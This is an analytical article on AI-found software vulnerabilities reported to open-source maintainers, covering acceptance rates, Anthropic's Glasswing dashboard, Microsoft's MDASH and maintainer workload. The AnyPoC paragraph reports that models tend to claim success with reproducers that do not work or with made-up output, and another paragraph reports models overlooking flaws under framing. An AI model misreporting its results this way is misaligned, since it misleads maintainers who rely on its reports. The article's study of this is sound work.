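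To test their own advice, Liu and colleagues submitted 53 reports of bugs that AI had discovered through fuzzing, which means running a program on large numbers of generated inputs until something breaks. Maintainers accepted 37, rejected 2 and had not ruled on 14. The acceptance rate is 69.81 percent across all 53 reports but 94.87 percent across the 39 with a verdict, so it depends heavily on how undecided reports are treated.

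The paper compares the 69.81 percent with a rate of 25.51 percent "in our dataset." According to its appendix, the lower figure describes only the 396 AI-discovered reports. That is the right group to compare with, but the same choice of denominator matters there too. The counts below follow from the published percentages:

| Group | Valid | Invalid | Undecided | Valid, of all | Valid, of decided |
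|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The researchers' own 53 | 37 | 2 | 14 | 69.8% | 94.9% |
| AI-discovered | 101 | 48 | 247 | 25.5% | 67.8% |
| AI-assisted | 814 | 516 | 1,178 | 32.5% | 61.2% |
| Suspected AI | 22 | 35 | 39 | 22.9% | 38.6% |
| No known AI use | about 34,500 | about 32,800 | about 50,700 | 29.2% | 51.3% |

The researchers' submissions had 2.7 times the success rate of the AI-discovered group across all reports, but only 1.4 times the rate among reports that received a decision, so much of their advantage came from receiving a decision more often.

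Neither rate measures how many of the reports were correct. The share of valid reports in the AI-discovered group could be anywhere from 25.5 percent, if none of the undecided reports are valid, to 88 percent, if all of them are. For the researchers' 53 submissions, the range is 70 to 96 percent. Because the ranges overlap, the verdicts alone can't establish that the researchers' reports were more often correct, though they probably were.

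It is even harder to attribute the difference to the advice. The researchers reran every reproducer on the latest version, had colleagues check for mistakes before submission, and answered maintainers' questions. But all their bugs came from fuzzing, which produces a concrete failing input. Only 4 percent of the AI-discovered reports in the dataset came from fuzzing, while about half came from reading source code. A fair test would have sent similar bugs to similar projects with and without the extra preparation. Neither of the two rejected reports described an invented bug. The maintainers thought one problem was not worth fixing, and the other failure appeared only with special error-detecting tools switched on.

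The study's most encouraging result is that the valid share of decided AI-involved reports rose by an estimated 4.89 percentage points per quarter. Undecided reports complicate this result too, because their share of all AI-involved reports grew over the same period, from 43 percent in 2024 to 52 percent in the first nine months of 2026.

An invented example shows how a growing backlog could produce such a rise without any improvement in the reports. Suppose maintainers receive 100 reports, confirm 30, reject 27 and leave 43 undecided. The valid share of decided reports is 30 of 57, or 53 percent. Later they receive another 100 reports of the same quality but are busier. They again confirm 30 but reject only 18, leaving undecided 9 that they would have rejected before. The valid share is now 30 of 48, or 62.5 percent.

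The bias could also be in the opposite direction if maintainers dismiss obvious nonsense quickly but take months to confirm subtle, real bugs. In any case, ten points is much less than the estimated trend, which is roughly 37 points between an average quarter of 2024 and one of 2026. Better reports therefore probably explain part of the trend, and curl's recovery over the same period supports this. However, the researchers estimated the trend only for AI-involved reports, so some of it may reflect a change in how readily these projects confirm reports of any kind.

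### Reproducers and written explanations

Liu and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the 68,773 decided reports to see which uses of AI were associated with valid reports. The model accounted for the project, the quarter, the completeness of the report and how the bug was found. They give the results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and an odds ratio of 1 means no association.

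Using AI to reproduce or test a bug had an odds ratio of 2.25 for confirmation, which corresponds to a chance of about 69 percent for a report that would otherwise have an even chance. The estimate is rough, with a confidence interval from 1.16 to 4.38. The odds ratio was 1.42 for using AI for diagnosis and 1.05 for using it to write the report, the latter being indistinguishable from no association.

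These associations don't prove that AI reproduction makes reports better. People who try to reproduce a bug will drop some false reports before sending them, because nobody can genuinely reproduce a bug that doesn't exist, but these people may also be more careful in other ways. Whatever the cause, the filtering may be useful enough for a maintainer deciding what to require from reporters.

Maintainers rejected 8 of the 34 reproducers that the researchers could identify as AI-made (23.53 percent), compared with 5.14 percent of the others. The sample is too small to give a precise rate, but the gap is too wide to put down to chance. Even in reports they confirmed, maintainers rejected or corrected about a third of the technical claims and about a third of the proposed fixes.

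Maintainers themselves have started using AI for this checking. The share of their replies that involved AI rose from 0.07 percent in 2024 to 3.4 percent in the first nine months of 2026, mostly for investigating code and recommending fixes. Bots wrote about two-thirds of these replies over the whole period, and five projects accounted for most of those in 2026, so the practice was still far from widespread.

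Finders can also automate the checking before they send a report. In *AnyPoC*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a system in which one AI agent fact-checks a candidate finding, another writes and runs a reproducer, and a third reruns it independently. They added the third step because models tend to report success with reproducers that don't work or output that is made up. In one case the fact-checking agent rejected a claim about Wasmtime, which runs WebAssembly programs, after finding that Rust's rules had changed between two versions of the language's documentation.

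The researchers fed the system more than 2,000 candidates from 12 large programs, including Firefox and OpenSSL, and ended up with 121 new bugs. Developers confirmed 108 and had fixed 92 when the paper appeared. The confirmed bugs were 89 percent of those that survived the checks, but only about 5 percent of the candidates. The developers' experience was closer to the 89 percent, because the researchers did not leave them to sort through all the unverified candidates.

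### Why bounty programs reject reports

*From Reviewers' Lens* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) covers verdicts on security claims. It uses 9,942 public reports from HackerOne, of which the researchers classed 8,542 as valid and 1,400 as invalid. The bounty programs on HackerOne include those of companies and government bodies as well as open-source projects.

That makes 86 percent valid, while curl confirmed only around 15 percent even in good years. The two figures are not comparable, because many programs publish only a selection of their reports, and a fixed vulnerability is more attractive to publish than a rejected claim. The collection is useful for studying why reports are rejected, but not how often.

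Many of the rejected reports were factually correct. Zheng and colleagues categorized the reasons for rejection for one type of claim, information disclosure, in which a system reveals something it should keep secret. Some of those reports described problems that nobody could reproduce. Others described files that were public on purpose, test passwords that gave no access, risks that the bounty program had knowingly accepted, or flaws in someone else's software. One report correctly stated that a website revealed the location of files on its server, but the site was outside the program's scope.

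Such decisions are hard for a model to predict from a report's text alone because they depend on facts that the report may not mention. In one test, OpenAI's 2025 model GPT-5 recognized 91 percent of the valid reports but only 28 percent of the invalid ones. Its overall accuracy was 82 percent, lower than the roughly 86 percent it would have scored by calling every report valid.

Showing GPT-5 similar past reports, with the reasons for any rejections, raised the share of invalid information-disclosure reports it caught from 29 percent to 86 percent. But about four in ten of the reports it labeled invalid were valid, so a project that let it close reports automatically would lose real findings. Giving it only the list of systems covered by the bounty program barely helped.

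Zheng and colleagues also suspected that reviewers favor well-known reporters. They found 259 pairs of very similar reports with different outcomes. In 155 pairs the person with the higher reputation score got the better result, in 66 the person with the lower score did, and in 38 the scores were equal. Some favoritism is possible, but good outcomes also improve reputations, because HackerOne raises a reporter's score when a program resolves a report. The pairs could also come from different programs, whose sites may have needed different answers. In the paper's main example, two people reported that an attacker could hide a web page inside another page to capture a visitor's clicks. Palo Alto Software fixed the problem on an app site, while Kubernetes took no action because a captured click on its site could not change anything sensitive.

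### How wording distorts severity

Stenberg complained that OSS Scanner too readily labelled bugs as vulnerabilities, and researchers have measured a similar pattern. In *Narratives Mislead*, Feng, Li and Zhang (2026) had eight language models rate the severity of the flaws in 240 reports from the bounty platform Huntr. They compared the ratings with severity scores that the reporter and the software's owner had agreed on. Those scores use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10 and has formal rules for judging how an attack works and what damage it does.

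The best combination of model and prompt assigned the right severity level to 49.58 percent of the reports. Always answering "medium" would have been right for 39.17 percent. The models tended to rate severity too high, and every combination did so for at least 45 percent of the reports. When the prompt included a worked example, no model correctly rated more than one of the 25 low-severity flaws.

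Feng and colleagues studied the models' reasoning on four reports and traced the inflation to three habits:

- **Treating possible damage as actual damage.** One flaw let an attacker overwrite files, and the report mentioned that the attacker could use this to plant login keys. The agreed score included no loss of confidential data. Every model that gave a usable rating put that loss at "high."
- **Confusing serious damage with a wider breach.** CVSS adds to the score when an attack gets past the limits of what the vulnerable program is allowed to control. Its own documentation gives the example of a flaw in Microsoft Word that compromises system files but stays within those limits. All eight models said that the attack crossed them.
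- **Filling gaps with the worst case.** When a report omitted a detail, such as whether an attacker could reach the faulty code over a network, models often noted the gap and then raised the severity anyway.

The habits help explain why low scores were so rare. One believable route to serious harm is enough for a high score, but a low score needs some evidence that no worse route exists, which reports seldom provide. Reporters have little reason to include it, since bounties usually grow with severity. Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues (2025), in *From Description to Score*, had blamed missing context for many of the mistakes that models made when scoring more than 31,000 short CVE descriptions. Full reports supply more context, but much of it is the reporter's argument for a high score.

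Most of the eight models were old by late 2026, so the accuracy figures probably don't apply to current ones. In a small follow-up on four of the Huntr reports, Claude Opus 5.5 made no arithmetic mistakes and got the Word example right, though the published answer may have been in its training data. It still scored one report too high. The report said that a website let users change their email address without entering a password, and the model gave it 6.1 on the grounds that an attacker could go on to take over the account, which the reporter had never claimed. The score fell to 4.2 after another copy of the model rewrote the report to separate what the reporter showed from what the reporter claimed.

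Whether 4.2 is more accurate depends on the source used for comparison. Huntr scored the flaw 8.1, and the US government's National Vulnerability Database scored it 3.5. The two sources differed on three of the four reports. Some of what the main test counted as model error may therefore be ordinary disagreement between experts, although that would not explain why the models consistently scored too high.

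Wording can also make models miss real flaws. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) tested how a prompt's framing affects models that search code for vulnerabilities. When prompts stressed the benefit of declaring code safe, such as keeping development moving, the models overlooked even obvious flaws. If a project uses a model to sort incoming reports, reporters' wording could make the model overrate the severity of some flaws, and the project's own instructions to save maintainers' time could make it dismiss others.

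## What AI developers' disclosure records show

Studies of public bug trackers miss most security reports, because finders usually send those privately. AI developers know what they have sent, and some publish their totals, with Anthropic's being unusually detailed. In April 2026 the company started Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 partner organizations access to its Mythos model to search their own software for flaws. Anthropic also scans open-source projects itself, using Mythos and other Claude models. For those projects, it publishes a dashboard of running totals and a ledger of each finding it has reported or plans to report.

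### From 37,966 candidates to 629 patches

The November figures in this table come from the November 2 update of Anthropic's dashboard, and the May figures come from the first version, dated May 22 (Anthropic, 2026).

| Stage | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate findings | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Judged valid by those firms | 1,726 | 6,009 |
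| Reported to maintainers after that review | 467 | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without it | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| All reports to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 97 | 629 |

The glossary in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that Claude produced, before anyone has checked it. A candidate can reach a maintainer in two ways. One of six outside security firms may reproduce the flaw, rate its severity and write a report, or Anthropic may send the finding directly without that independent check. In May Anthropic labeled all its direct reports as sent at the maintainers' request. By November it had dropped those words from the label and described a request as only one of the circumstances in which it reports directly.

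Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, pointed out to a security mailing list that Anthropic uses "disclosed" to mean "reported to maintainers," not made public.

In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) described human capacity to validate findings as the bottleneck. By November, the outside firms had reviewed 17 percent of the candidates. Capacity to report findings was apparently also a constraint. The firms had judged 6,009 findings valid, but only 1,862 had gone to maintainers after review. Some of the other 4,147 are probably duplicates. Anthropic says many confirmed bugs are still waiting because neither it nor the firms have had the capacity to report them.

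Maintainers had patched 629 flaws by November, or 12.4 percent of the 5,087 reports and 1.7 percent of the 37,966 candidates. In May, those shares were 6.1 percent and 0.4 percent.

The 12.4 percent is the share of reports that were followed by a released fix. It isn't an acceptance rate, because maintainers may have confirmed many flaws they have not yet fixed. It also doesn't show that the reports caused the fixes, because Anthropic counts a patch that arrives after its report even if the maintainer never replied, and in some of those cases someone else may have reported the same flaw.

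The 1.7 percent is the share of all the candidate vulnerabilities Anthropic announced that had been fixed. It does not imply a 98 percent failure rate, because no outside firm had reviewed most of the candidates and most had never been reported to a maintainer.

The dashboard doesn't show how many reports maintainers confirmed as vulnerabilities, so readers can't calculate a confirmation rate from it. A report counts as "acknowledged" if a maintainer responded at all, even to reject it. The acknowledged share fell from 91 percent in May to 71 percent in November. Part of the fall may be because maintainers hadn't had time to answer newer reports, and part because some reports went directly to people who hadn't asked for them.

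Maintainers seem to have dealt with serious flaws first. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May, estimated that 530 of the reports sent by then concerned high- or critical-severity flaws. Maintainers had patched 75 of those, or 14 percent. That leaves 22 patches for about 1,066 reports of less severe flaws, or 2 percent. However, about nine in ten of the less severe reports had not gone through outside review, a higher share than among the severe ones, so the gap could also reflect the quality of the reports.

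### What the 94.2 percent covers

Anthropic reports a true-positive rate of 94.2 percent (6,009 of 6,376). This rate is based on the judgment of the reviewing firms, which usually decide whether a finding is real before any maintainer has seen it. Anthropic counts real bugs as true positives even if they had already been reported, or if the maintainer is unlikely to fix them because they fall outside the project's threat model or sit in code that attackers can't normally reach. For example, a bug that lets a corrupted disk image crash the Linux kernel could count as a true positive even though the kernel's maintainers would treat it as an ordinary bug.

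Anthropic has a fair reason for this definition, since maintainers give their verdicts later, and sometimes not at all. It also acknowledges that a firm may have judged wrongly, and recommends the number of patches as a more reliable but slower sign of impact.

Anthropic prioritizes findings of critical and high severity, so the reviewed findings were not a random sample. In May, reviewers had assessed 1,752 findings that Mythos rated high or critical, nearly as many as the 1,900 the firms had reviewed in total, although only 27 percent of all candidates had those ratings. flyingpenguin's blog post *Mythos Grading Mythos* objected at the time that the true-positive rate "is a statement about the 1,752, not the 23,019."

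This selection could raise or lower the rate. Severe memory errors may be easier to reproduce than vague weaknesses, which would raise it. But models tend to exaggerate severity, so the candidates rated most severe may include more overblown claims. Most of the low-rated claims in curl's OSS Scanner batch described a real problem, though curl accepted few of them as vulnerabilities. This is some evidence that the less severe candidates are also mostly real.

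The rate also leaves out most of the reports maintainers received. Of the reports Anthropic had sent by November, 63 percent went out without outside review. The company's policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, nevertheless states that its reports generally reflect findings that a human researcher has reviewed and confirmed.

The rise in the rate, from 90.8 percent in May to 94.2 percent, also needs some explanation. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) gives the figures for August 26, when the firms had reviewed 5,008 findings, confirming 4,576 and rejecting 432. By November 2 they had reviewed 1,368 more, but the number of rejected findings had fallen to 367. Better findings can't reduce that number, so somebody must have reversed earlier rejections or removed some of them from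 the count. There may be a sound reason, such as a firm reproducing a flaw on a second attempt, but Anthropic doesn't mention one in its notes on changes between updates.

Severity ratings suggest that reviewers and maintainers judge findings differently. Anthropic compares Claude's rating with a firm's for 1,868 findings on the ledger, and the two agree exactly in 88 percent of cases. But Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, examined the findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), he reports that Claude rated 91.5 percent of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 percent.

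In May the firms judged 1,587 of Claude's high or critical findings to be real and kept 1,094 of them, or 69 percent, at those levels. In the November comparison the share was 96 percent, but the two groups of findings differ, and selection may partly explain the higher agreement. The November comparison covers only findings on the ledger, and findings that a firm has downgraded are less likely to get there because Anthropic reports severe flaws first.

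### The dispute over fixes

Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, criticized the May figures in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026). He wrote that almost none of the vulnerabilities had a patch, that something about the data seemed "fishy," and that Anthropic's refusal to release details was a big problem.

In November, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 217 fixes among the 37,966 findings, only 15 more than in its September analysis, along with 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn entries. Garrity, who wrote the analysis, had traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic, about 0.5 percent of those published in 2026 up to then, and knew of attacks using two of them. Cornelißen notes in *Glasswing* (2026) that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data. That gives it a reason to write sharply, but the individual numbers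 match Anthropic's.

The ledger has 217 entries with the status "fixed," while the dashboard counts 629 reported flaws for which maintainers have since released a fix. Cornelißen treats the 217 as part of the 629. The counts also differed earlier, with 27 in the ledger and 97 on the dashboard in the first version, and 202 and 421 in early September. In the autumn, the ledger gained 15 fixes and the dashboard gained 208.

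The disclosure window is probably one cause of the gap. Anthropic hides the project's name and the type of bug until the window closes, which under its 2026 policy was generally about 45 days after a patch became available. A patched flaw may keep the status "disclosed" until then. But the window can't explain the whole gap, because the 421 patches on the September dashboard were all at least 55 days old by November 2, and the ledger still had only 217 entries marked as fixed.

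Poor upkeep probably explains some of the rest, as Anthropic updates the ledger in occasional batches. *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (Garrity, 2026) reported in June that the ledger lacked CVE-2026-4747, a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had publicized when it launched Glasswing. By November, the dashboard listed the flaw.

Anthropic hasn't published enough to reconcile the two totals exactly. The 629 is the better estimate of fixes, and the 217 is a minimum that outsiders can inspect. VulnCheck's list of 442 CVEs also suggests that 217 is too low, although a CVE doesn't require a fix and some of the 442 may come from work outside the ledger. But Anthropic uses Claude to search for patches released without an advisory, so some of the 629 depend on Claude correctly matching a code change to a report.

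Anthropic's glossary defines a "duplicate" as a ledger entry for the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. Garrity, however, read the later jump in duplicates as confirmation of his September warning that other people would find and fix flaws while Anthropic held on to them. EconoTimes points out that the two earlier entries were labelled "merged" and that the categories are not directly comparable, so the rise from two to more than 1,600 was not the result of new events in the autumn.

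There is better evidence for Garrity's warning elsewhere. He found 18 flaws on the ledger that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

By October, Anthropic had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked for everything in bulk, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. The November dashboard shows 3,225 direct reports. Anthropic explains that it stopped counting many of the findings it had reported because they duplicated its other findings. Some maintainers therefore probably received the same bug more than once. The new total is a more accurate count of distinct flaws, but it leaves out duplicate reports that maintainers had to read.

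Not all of the 419 withdrawn entries were mistakes. Anthropic withdraws an entry when it retracts a finding or learns that the issue was already known, but also when somebody edits the details, which creates a new entry for the same flaw. It does not publish how many were withdrawn for each reason.

Figures based on the ledger also need care. Poireault describes the 5,276 entries left after removing duplicates and withdrawals as validated, real and unique vulnerabilities, but they can't all be validated, since most of Anthropic's reports went out without validation. He also says the 4,866 reported entries are almost 13 percent of the 5,276. They are 92 percent of that number, and 13 percent of the 37,966 candidates.

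**Few known attacks.** Two of the 442 CVEs, or 0.45 percent, are known to have been exploited. One was in Ghost, a publishing platform, and let anyone read its database without logging in. VulnCheck takes the 0.45 percent figure as evidence against the alarm that surrounded Mythos. The figure weakens any claim that attackers were already using these flaws widely, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous the flaws were, because those fixed before anyone attacks them leave no attacks to count. It also leaves out unnoticed attacks and attacks on flaws that Anthropic has found but not yet published. A useful comparison would need the exploited share of other CVEs with similar ages and severities.

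The 0.5 percent share of CVEs measures only publicly credited findings, a narrower meaning than VulnCheck gives it. Much of Glasswing's work took place inside companies, and Cornelißen observes that Anthropic's ledger omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft or Cisco find in their own products and patch quietly.

In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Most reports were still within the 90 days that its policy allowed for a fix, and some maintainers had probably fixed flaws without publishing an advisory. Maintainers were also overloaded, and some of them had asked Anthropic to slow down.

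In November, the recency of many reports could still explain some of the missing patches. According to the ledger, Anthropic had sent more than half of its reports since late August. But recency can't explain all the missing patches. Anthropic had sent 1,596 reports by May 22, more than five months earlier, and even if all 629 patches were for those reports, they would cover only 39 percent of them. This comparison is rough because Anthropic has since dropped some reports as duplicates.

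There is less evidence that many fixes go unannounced. Of the 97 patches that Anthropic knew about in May, 88 had a CVE or a GitHub advisory and nine had neither. The true number could be higher, because Anthropic is likely to miss unannounced patches. The November total of 733 identifiers doesn't show how many fixes went unannounced, because one flaw can have both a CVE and a GitHub advisory, and either can exist before there is a patch.

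Schneier's complaint about trust is harder to answer because coordinated disclosure involves keeping some details secret. Anthropic partly addresses this by publishing a hash of each finding, a short code computed from the text. Changing the text would change the code, so once Anthropic releases the details, readers can check that nobody has rewritten them since the hash was published.

The hashes can't confirm that a flaw is real or that a maintainer accepted it. They also don't prove an entry's date, which comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the hash. Even so, Garrity called the ledger a meaningful first step and described Anthropic as the first organization to do this publicly enough for outsiders to examine.

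### Smaller batches sent to outside projects

Microsoft's scanning system is code-named MDASH. Several members of its team came from the group that won the AI Cyber Challenge, a US government contest for systems that find and patch bugs automatically, according to Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026). The 99 private reports from its pilot with GitHub went to six projects supported by a GitHub fund for open-source security: AutoGPT, Caddy, Express, FastMCP, ImageMagick and Netty.

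By November 15, maintainers had made 55 fixes, equal to 56 percent of the reports, and had released 14 of them, equal to 14 percent. Which percentage to compare with Anthropic's 12.4 percent depends on what Anthropic means by "patched upstream." On its dashboard, Anthropic refers to fixes that maintainers have "created and released," which would make 14 percent the right comparison and the two rates almost equal. In its glossary, Anthropic requires only that a patch "has landed," which could include code that maintainers have merged but not released. The right comparison would then be 56 percent, more than four times Anthropic's rate.

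Other finders have published enough data to calculate at least one similar share. Cornelißen's small scanning service, KIberschutz, had reported 120 findings, each with a second check and a reproducer, to 15 projects. He says maintainers had fixed 80 percent of them.

| Finder and target | Date in 2026 | Reports | Reports with a fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 680 projects | November 2 | 5,087 | 629 patched (12%) |
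| Trail of Bits, 70 codebases | August | 2,036 | 466 merged (23%) |
| MDASH pilot, six projects | November 15 | 99 | 55 fixed (56%), 14 released (14%) |
| MDASH, Linux kernel | November 11 | 59 | 38 merged (64%) |
| KIberschutz, 15 projects | November 11 | 120 | about 96 fixed (80%) |

The smaller batches did better, probably because people checked them more carefully. The number of reports per project is a less convincing explanation. Projects received an average of 16 or 17 reports each from the MDASH pilot and seven or eight from Anthropic, although Anthropic sent some projects large batches.

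However, the reports differed in more than how carefully they were checked. The pilot's researchers worked out fixes as well as confirming flaws, and they chose projects that already had outside support. The Linux kernel has many paid developers. Maintainers also had more time to fix the flaws in some reports than in others, and each finder used its own definition of a report. The figure for KIberschutz comes from the person who runs it.

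Anthropic could provide a better test from its existing data by splitting the 629 patches into those from reports that outside firms had reviewed and those from reports it sent directly. Comparing reports of similar age and severity would then give some idea of how much the outside review helps. The dashboard can be filtered by severity but doesn't show this split.

The Microsoft records also have gaps. Wolf and Cochran give the pilot's raw findings only as "thousands," so readers can't calculate what share reached maintainers. It's also unclear how many of the other 44 reports maintainers had rejected, confirmed or not yet read. For the kernel work, Zhang reports eight working exploits that gave an ordinary local user full control of the machine. These are stronger evidence of danger than a CVE because they demonstrate the harm. But 21 of the 59 reports had no merged fix, and the totals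 don't show why.

A patch sent with the report can spare maintainers some of the work of fixing a flaw, but it doesn't reduce the large backlog of candidates awaiting review. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) describes engineers who worked directly with 19 projects, including Python, Go and curl. Maintainers had merged 37 of their patches by June 22. The merged work included new tests, automatic security scanning and features maintainers had long wanted, so 37 is not a count of repaired vulnerabilities. Some of these additions may prevent future flaws, a benefit that a count of fixed reports wouldn't include.

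For several other AI developers, the evidence comes from individual cases, such as the report from Google's Big Sleep and the small OpenAI batch that curl received. According to Garrity, AISLE found a flaw in OpenSSL and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported the same flaw. Successes like these leave out the findings that failed and the work needed to discard them, so they can't establish a success rate.

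### Companies that fix their own code

The largest numbers of fixes come from organizations working on software they control. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos, according to Anthropic's May progress report. That was more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Claude model. Cloudflare, which runs network services for websites, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Its staff considered the false positive rate better than that of human testers.

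Firefox is open source, so the license does not explain the contrast between Firefox and the outside projects that received Anthropic's reports. Mozilla employs people who can run the model, judge the findings against the browser's threat model, write the fixes and schedule the release, so nobody has to persuade a stranger to take an interest. A volunteer who receives the same findings by email has to do most of those jobs in their spare time, and can't tell in advance whether the sender was careful.

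Anthropic gives the same explanation for another figure. In the three weeks after it released Claude Security, a scanning product for business customers, the model Claude Opus 4.7 helped patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. By the end of those three weeks, maintainers had patched 97 of the flaws Anthropic had reported to open-source projects.

Anthropic says it has also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports this figure alongside the 629 open-source patches but counts them separately. The ratio between them means little, because an internal "security issue" could be a weak setting, an outdated program or a vulnerability in code, and the article doesn't say how many of the 18,000 were found by AI.

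Companies can also choose what to publish about themselves. Mozilla reported 271 Firefox fixes but not how many candidates its staff examined, and Cloudflare gave a count of bugs but not how many it had fixed. By late May, Glasswing's partners had together found more than ten thousand vulnerabilities that they or Anthropic rated high or critical. Anthropic gave no total for how many the partners had fixed.

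## What reports cost maintainers

Hardly any volunteer maintainers log the hours they spend on vulnerability reports, so most of the evidence on how much time the reports take comes from maintainers' own accounts of the reports they receive.

### Accounts from maintainers

One of the first complaints came in December 2024 from Seth Larson, who handles security reports for the programming language Python. In *Slop security reports for open source*, Larson (2024) described a worrying trend in these reports and suggested language models, misleading scanner output and reporters who don't think critically as possible causes. ITPro's *AI 'slop security reports' are driving open source maintainers mad* quotes his explanation that slop reports look plausible at first glance, so somebody has to spend time refuting them. Larson added that outsiders had trouble seeing the problem because the reports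 were spread across thousands of projects, and because the sensitivity of security reports discourages maintainers from comparing notes or asking for help.

The maintainers of Log4j, a Java logging library, say their bug bounty program received 32 reports in the 17 months to November 2025, which led to three published vulnerabilities. It then received 50 in three months, about nine times the earlier monthly rate. In *Addressing AI-slop in security reports*, one maintainer, ppkarwasz, compared the situation to a denial-of-service attack and estimated that perhaps one report in twenty described even a minor legitimate issue.

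If one in twenty reports was real, that would be two or three real issues in three months, compared with three vulnerabilities in the previous 17 months. Real findings may therefore have arrived faster than before, along with far more invalid reports. The comparison is loose because a minor legitimate issue may not be serious enough to become a published vulnerability.

Willy Tarreau, who helps handle reports to the Linux kernel's security list, described a different experience in a comment reproduced by Willison (2026). He wrote that the list had received two or three reports a week about two years earlier, then perhaps ten a week over the past year, with AI slop accounting for the increase. From the start of 2026 it received five to ten a day, very roughly fifteen to twenty times the original volume, and most were correct. The team brought in more maintainers to cope. Duplicate reports,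 which the team had never seen before, now arrived every day.

Greg Kroah-Hartman, who has been on the Linux kernel's security team since 2005, was not much bothered by bad AI-generated reports. Willison quotes him calling them "kind of funny" because they were obviously wrong. Around late February 2026, valid reports started to arrive. According to Briefly's *Linux kernel czar says AI bug reports aren't slop anymore*, he said in the same interview that nobody seemed to know the reason for the change, and that a team as large as the kernel's could handle the new reports.

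Less than two months later, Linux creator Linus Torvalds called the security list "almost entirely unmanageable." According to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*, he complained that people were spending all their time forwarding reports or replying that somebody had fixed the bug a week or a month before.

Most of the reported bugs were still ordinary bugs, not vulnerabilities. In his April patches, Tarreau warned reporters that sending ordinary bugs to the security list doesn't get them fixed faster and takes time away from other reports.

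Later in the year, Kroah-Hartman wrote in his slides *LLMs and the kernel security process* that even the best models are wrong a quarter of the time. He listed ways the team had adapted, including funding for a full-time developer to help the security list. He also predicted a "rough 18 months."

The kernel's public records also suggest a growing workload. According to *The Linux Kernel Is Approaching 2,000 CVEs Per Release* (2026), developers fixed around 500 CVEs in a typical release up to Linux 6.19, more than 1,000 in each release since 7.0, and nearly 2,000 in the latest releases. These totals include flaws that people found without AI, and they don't measure how long each fix took.

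Some of this work may be temporary. rgmoore (2026), in *Significant raise of reports*, quotes Tarreau's suspicion that people are now reporting bugs faster than developers write new ones. If so, the kernel is clearing a long backlog, and part of the current work comes from old mistakes.

The people sending reports have changed too. In a July 2026 message archived by Openwall (2026), a maintainer agreed that slop was declining but regretted that bug reports no longer came mainly from users who had run into a defect and wanted help. The maintainer said the vast majority now came from "researchers" who wanted to make a name for themselves or promote a code-auditing service, and that the bugs had not stopped anybody from using the software. This is a fair complaint about priorities but a weaker argument about security, because an attacker can exploit a bug that no ordinary user would ever trigger.

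### A survey and a study of online discussions

In October 2026 the Linux Foundation published *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era*, a survey of 234 open-source contributors and maintainers, sponsored by Red Hat, on AI's effect on open-source work in general. Its estimate of slop covers pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code), not vulnerability reports.

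*Red Hat Funded a Report That Estimates 25% of PRs Are AI* (Rudra, 2026) reports that 59 percent of maintainers said they were receiving more contributions, rising to 69 percent in projects with more than 50 contributors. Respondents estimated that a quarter of incoming pull requests were AI slop, or 31 percent in the large projects. In those projects, 64 percent of maintainers said reviews now took longer, and their most common concerns were burnout (63 percent) and the quality of contributions (60 percent).

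The three-point difference between burnout and quality is too small to show which ranks higher. A random sample of 234 people would have a margin of error of about six points, and large-project maintainers were only some of the 234 respondents, so their margin would be larger. The 25 percent figure is an average of 111 people's guesses, not a count of pull requests. It might be a decent guide to how maintainers experience their queues, but it isn't a measured rate of slop, and it is even less suitable as a false positive rate for vulnerability reports.

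The survey is also weak evidence that maintainers of large projects have the heaviest personal workloads, because the published shares don't show how many submissions each reviewer handles. Zorz (2026), in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*, points out that large projects reported the most slop and the most complaints about slow reviews, though one might expect them to spread the extra work across more reviewers. But if 31 percent of a project's pull requests are slop and twenty people review them, each reviewer may still have less to do than the only maintainer of a small project.

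Some answers seem to conflict. People who use AI estimated that it cut their review time by more than 40 percent, according to Zorz, and three in four maintainers use it to help check contributions. AI may speed up the reading of each change even as more of the incoming changes need several rounds of questions, or people may overestimate their savings. Sixty percent of contributors said that they check AI-generated code line by line and test it fully before submitting it. That is hard to reconcile with maintainers' estimates of slop, unless the other contributors submit a great deal or the 60 percent are less careful than they think.

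*An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (Baltes, Cheong and Treude, 2026) analyzes 1,154 posts from developers' discussions on Hacker News and three Reddit forums. The researchers found the discussions in September 2025 by searching for the exact phrase "AI slop". They used Claude Code to label the posts by theme, then one of them checked every label and changed 234.

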